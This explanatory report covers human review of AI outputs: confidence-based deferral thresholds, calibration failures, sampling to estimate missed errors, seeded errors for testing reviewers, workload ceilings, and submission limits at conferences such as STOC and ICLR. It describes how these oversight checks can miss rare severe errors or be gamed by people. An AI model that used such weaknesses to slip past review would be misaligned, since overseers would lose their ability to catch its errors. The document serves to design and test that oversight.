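The 90% is an assumption, because nobody reviewed the deferred cases. It may be too high, since the agents were least confident in those cases. For the agents to pass, reviewers would have to get at least 68% of Sonnet 5's deferred cases right and 81% of GPT-5.4's. If reviewers simply accepted the agent's answers, reliability would be about 73%, below the target.

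Chatrath and colleagues also chose this pair to illustrate their point. A comparison at a single target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on their own, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to which answers were correct. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. The nearest threshold available for Qwen made it far more reliable than the target required.

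### When confidence is a poor guide

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. An overconfident system can still rank its answers well. If it overstates its confidence in every answer by ten points, the order stays the same and the organisation only has to raise the threshold.

The ranking fails when the system is more overconfident about some kinds of output than others. Suppose the system assigns 99% confidence to both its meeting summaries and its drug-dose calculations, but 1% of the summaries and 10% of the calculations are wrong. The ranking then undervalues each minute spent checking a dose calculation by a factor of ten, and reviewers may never reach the calculations.

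Ranking answers is also impossible when most of their scores are equal. In the READY study, Gemini-3.1-Pro's confidence scores took only five different values. In the first half of the cases, the only threshold that met the target was one that sent every answer to a person, so the model passed only with full human review.

An organisation can test a system's calibration by comparing the system's stated confidence with actual results, separately for each kind of output. It can also rank outputs by facts that don't depend on that confidence, such as the amount of a payment or whether a second system gave a different answer.

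### Sampling the rest

Some errors will always be among the outputs ranked at the bottom. Checking a random sample of those outputs shows roughly how many. It also provides the feedback that a deferral algorithm lacks on cases it doesn't pass to a person.

If a share p of the outputs is bad, the chance that one random output is good is 1 − p. The chance that n of them are all good is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one bad output is

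1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1%, this reaches 95% when 0.99^n falls to 0.05. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or just over 298, so the sample needs 299 outputs.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

A sample of 299 with no errors is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 100 bad outputs in 10,000. The calculation assumes the reviewer recognises every bad output in the sample. If she catches only 60%, she needs to sample 498 outputs instead of 299, so it is worth checking sampled outputs more slowly than usual.

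In the worked example, 20 of the roughly 9,300 unread outputs are bad. A sample of 299 has slightly less than an even chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% requires checking about 1,400 outputs, which takes 140 hours, nearly three times what the office spends on its riskiest 500. The office could instead sample 30 outputs a week and reach 1,400 in about eleven months, but if the system changes in the meantime, the earlier results may no longer apply.

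Sampling usually misses rare, catastrophic errors. Suppose one output in 100 contains an error that costs £50, and one in 100,000 contains an error that costs £10 million. Averaged over all outputs, the common error costs 50p per output and the rare one costs £100. A sample of 299 outputs has a 95% chance of including the common error and a 0.3% chance of including the rare one. The office would probably find a few £50 errors and miss the kind that accounts for more than 99% of its expected loss.

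A sample large enough to find the rare error would take about 30,000 hours to check. The office would do better to identify the outputs that could cause such a loss, like instructions to transfer large sums, and review all of them. If only 200 in every 100,000 outputs are of this kind, the review takes 20 hours. The office can also delay large transfers so that someone can cancel a bad one, or bar the system from making them.

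Average reliability hides this problem because it counts a spelling mistake and a £10 million loss as one failure each. Chatrath and colleagues propose a method that lets an organisation set a separate limit on the chance of a severe failure, or on the average loss in the worst cases.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports test their X-ray screeners with software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns that the threat was fake if she flags it, or what she missed if she passes the bag. Managers use these pictures, which are seeded errors, to measure how many threats a screener catches. They can't measure this with ordinary bags because nobody knows what was in the ones she passed.

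Seeded errors have already exposed weak checking of mammograms and approval prompts. They may also improve checking while increasing false alarms, as bursts of frequent targets with feedback did in experiments by Wolfe's group. At an airport, more false alarms would mean opening more harmless bags.

An office can also use seeded errors to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. In the worked example, suppose it adds 30 seeded errors to the riskiest 500 outputs. The reviewers catch 18 of the 30 (60%) and find 12 real errors. If the real errors are as hard to spot as the seeded ones, there were 12 / 0.6 = 20 of them, so the reviewers missed 8. With only 30 seeded errors, the true catch rate could be from about 41% to 77%, so the reviewers may have missed as few as 4 real errors or as many as 18. The test adds three hours to the 50 they already spend.

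Reviewers can game such a test. A reviewer who flags everything will catch every planted error, so the office has to count false alarms too. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, especially if the office reuses a small set or makes them too obvious. The Princeton test of AI citation checkers, for example, included obvious errors in the form of citations to an invented series of law reports.

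*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites a related experiment at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, in which an AI assistant checked authors' answers to a submission checklist. Compliance with the checklist improved, but authors could satisfy the assistant with made-up justifications.

The best seeded errors are probably real ones that the office found earlier, through its random samples or from complaints. The office should replace them often and, before releasing any output, remove those that reviewers missed. Reviewers also have less reason to game the test if managers use the results to adjust workloads rather than to punish people.

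Some organisations test reviewers by giving them the same item twice. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) describes seven reviewers who each saw about 179 of their images again. Three gave the same answers every time, and the other four each changed their answers on two or three images. When two people reviewed the same images, they disagreed on 8.9%, although these were among the hardest images to read. The researchers decided they didn't need a second reviewer. But a reviewer can repeat a mistake, and two reviewers can make the same one, so these tests can't replace seeded errors.

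### Workload ceilings

If measurements show that reviewers catch fewer errors when they are busy, the system has to slow down. A limit on unreviewed work does this automatically. For example, a software team could cap its coding agents at ten unreviewed changes in total, so that once they reach the cap they stop proposing changes until somebody reviews one.

The ceiling has to leave some spare time, because queues grow long well before reviewers are fully busy. In a standard model with one reviewer and outputs that arrive at random, the average wait is r / (1 − r) times the length of a check, where r is the fraction of time she is busy. With six-minute checks, outputs wait 24 minutes on average when she is busy 80% of the time, nearly two hours at 95% and about ten hours at 99%.

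With a ceiling on each reviewer's workload, a shortage of reviewers causes delays that managers can see. They can then hire someone, improve the software checks or accept less output. Without a ceiling, reviewers will probably read faster to keep up, and the only sign of the shortage will be missed errors that nobody counts. Delay is harmful when the output is a medical result or an urgent payment, so those cases need a separate queue with reserved reviewer time.

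Counting outputs can understate the work of checking them. Naito compares a patent application that has three claims and ten pages with one that has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. He proposes scoring each submission on features like these, which software can count without judging the content, and limiting the total score of the submissions that reviewers receive. One reason to combine several features is that an applicant might try to lower the score by cutting one and expanding another.

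### Limits on submissions

A company can slow its own AI system, but a patent office or a scientific conference can't slow the systems its applicants use. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Such institutions can limit how much each person submits. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month.

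Naito argues that such limits help for longer than extra reviewers do because they slow the growth of the work. If the review load grows by 30% a year, cutting that growth to 15% nearly doubles the time before the load exceeds a fixed capacity. In his simulations, his proposed limits gained a median of three years over adding capacity alone. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if the effect of the limits faded within about six years. He chose the simulation ranges himself, so the results illustrate his argument but don't predict what a real institution would gain.

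The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced limits for its 2027 edition. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools make it much easier to write papers on important questions without understanding them. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

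STOC now limits each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the presenter to be a visible human author and treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

In early November, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years and more than the organisers had expected. The video deadline was still two weeks away, so the final number may be lower. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member would read about 50, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers.

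The rules therefore did not keep submissions at their earlier level, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them. Submissions to two other theory conferences had risen by 50% and 66%, though their deadlines were earlier, when AI tools were weaker. A limit of five papers per person stops anyone from sending in dozens, but it does not stop the total from rising when more people submit.

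The video addresses those papers too, because each one takes an author time to make. A person who understands a paper can explain it without much trouble, but someone who had an AI system write it would have to study it first. If a video takes a day to prepare, authors would spend 1,665 working days on the 1,665 videos. Watching them all would take reviewers about 700 hours, but they don't have to watch any and can keep that time for doubtful cases.

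Most of this burden falls on honest authors. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, supports some of the rules but warns that the limit of five could hurt students whose advisers are on many papers. It also warns that judging papers by their videos could hurt non-native English speakers and worsen unconscious bias. Naming the authors adds to the risk of bias, because STOC had begun hiding names from reviewers in 2023.

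STOC's documents partly conflict on how much a talk should count. The policy explanation says that the paper is still the main thing being evaluated, but the video instructions let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A nervous speaker with a correct proof could lose her place at the conference. The conference could reduce this risk by using a poor talk only as a reason to question the authors further. It does let authors ask for an exception to any rule, which could help a student who has reached the limit through no fault of her own.

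ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, set its limit at 20 papers per author. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted, so this limit burdens honest authors very little. A second, harsher rule lets authors submit only one paper that has no author qualified to serve as a reviewer.

About 20% of the previous year's submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The conference rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. But ICLR says many of them were excellent. The rule will hold back some good newcomers, as well as established researchers from other fields. It also gives people a reason to list a qualified reviewer as an author of a paper they did not work on.

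### Raising capacity instead

Conferences could avoid some of these problems by having reviewers read less of each paper. The *Call For Papers* for ASPLOS, a computer systems conference, describes a first round in which reviewers read only two pages of each submission. Authors can submit freely, but a good paper with a weak opening may not get past that round.

AI could also write the reviews. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* (2026) describes a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard, who run a service that pays academics to review draft papers. They compared 134 of its human reviews with Claude Opus's reviews of the same papers. A second AI model preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors compared ten pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The result is more convincing because King had expected to find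 good justification for human reviewing.

You et al. oppose training AI to imitate human reviews. In their theoretical model, as reviewers verify a smaller share of papers, authors gain more by making their work look good and less by making it right. AI that writes plausible reviews without verifying anything would not change that incentive. They want AI to test a paper's claims, for example by checking whether its code does what the paper says, and to leave a record that people can inspect.

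In *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, Dougherty and Kiesler (2026) suggest a similar division, with software verifying references and people judging a paper's significance. They cite an estimate that about 147,000 invented references appeared in scientific papers in 2025. Human judgement is also inconsistent. In a NeurIPS experiment they describe, two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed on 43.

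The Harvard editors judged how good the reviews were, which doesn't establish how many of the papers' mistakes each review found. A journal could measure that by planting known errors in a set of papers and giving the papers to both human and AI reviewers.
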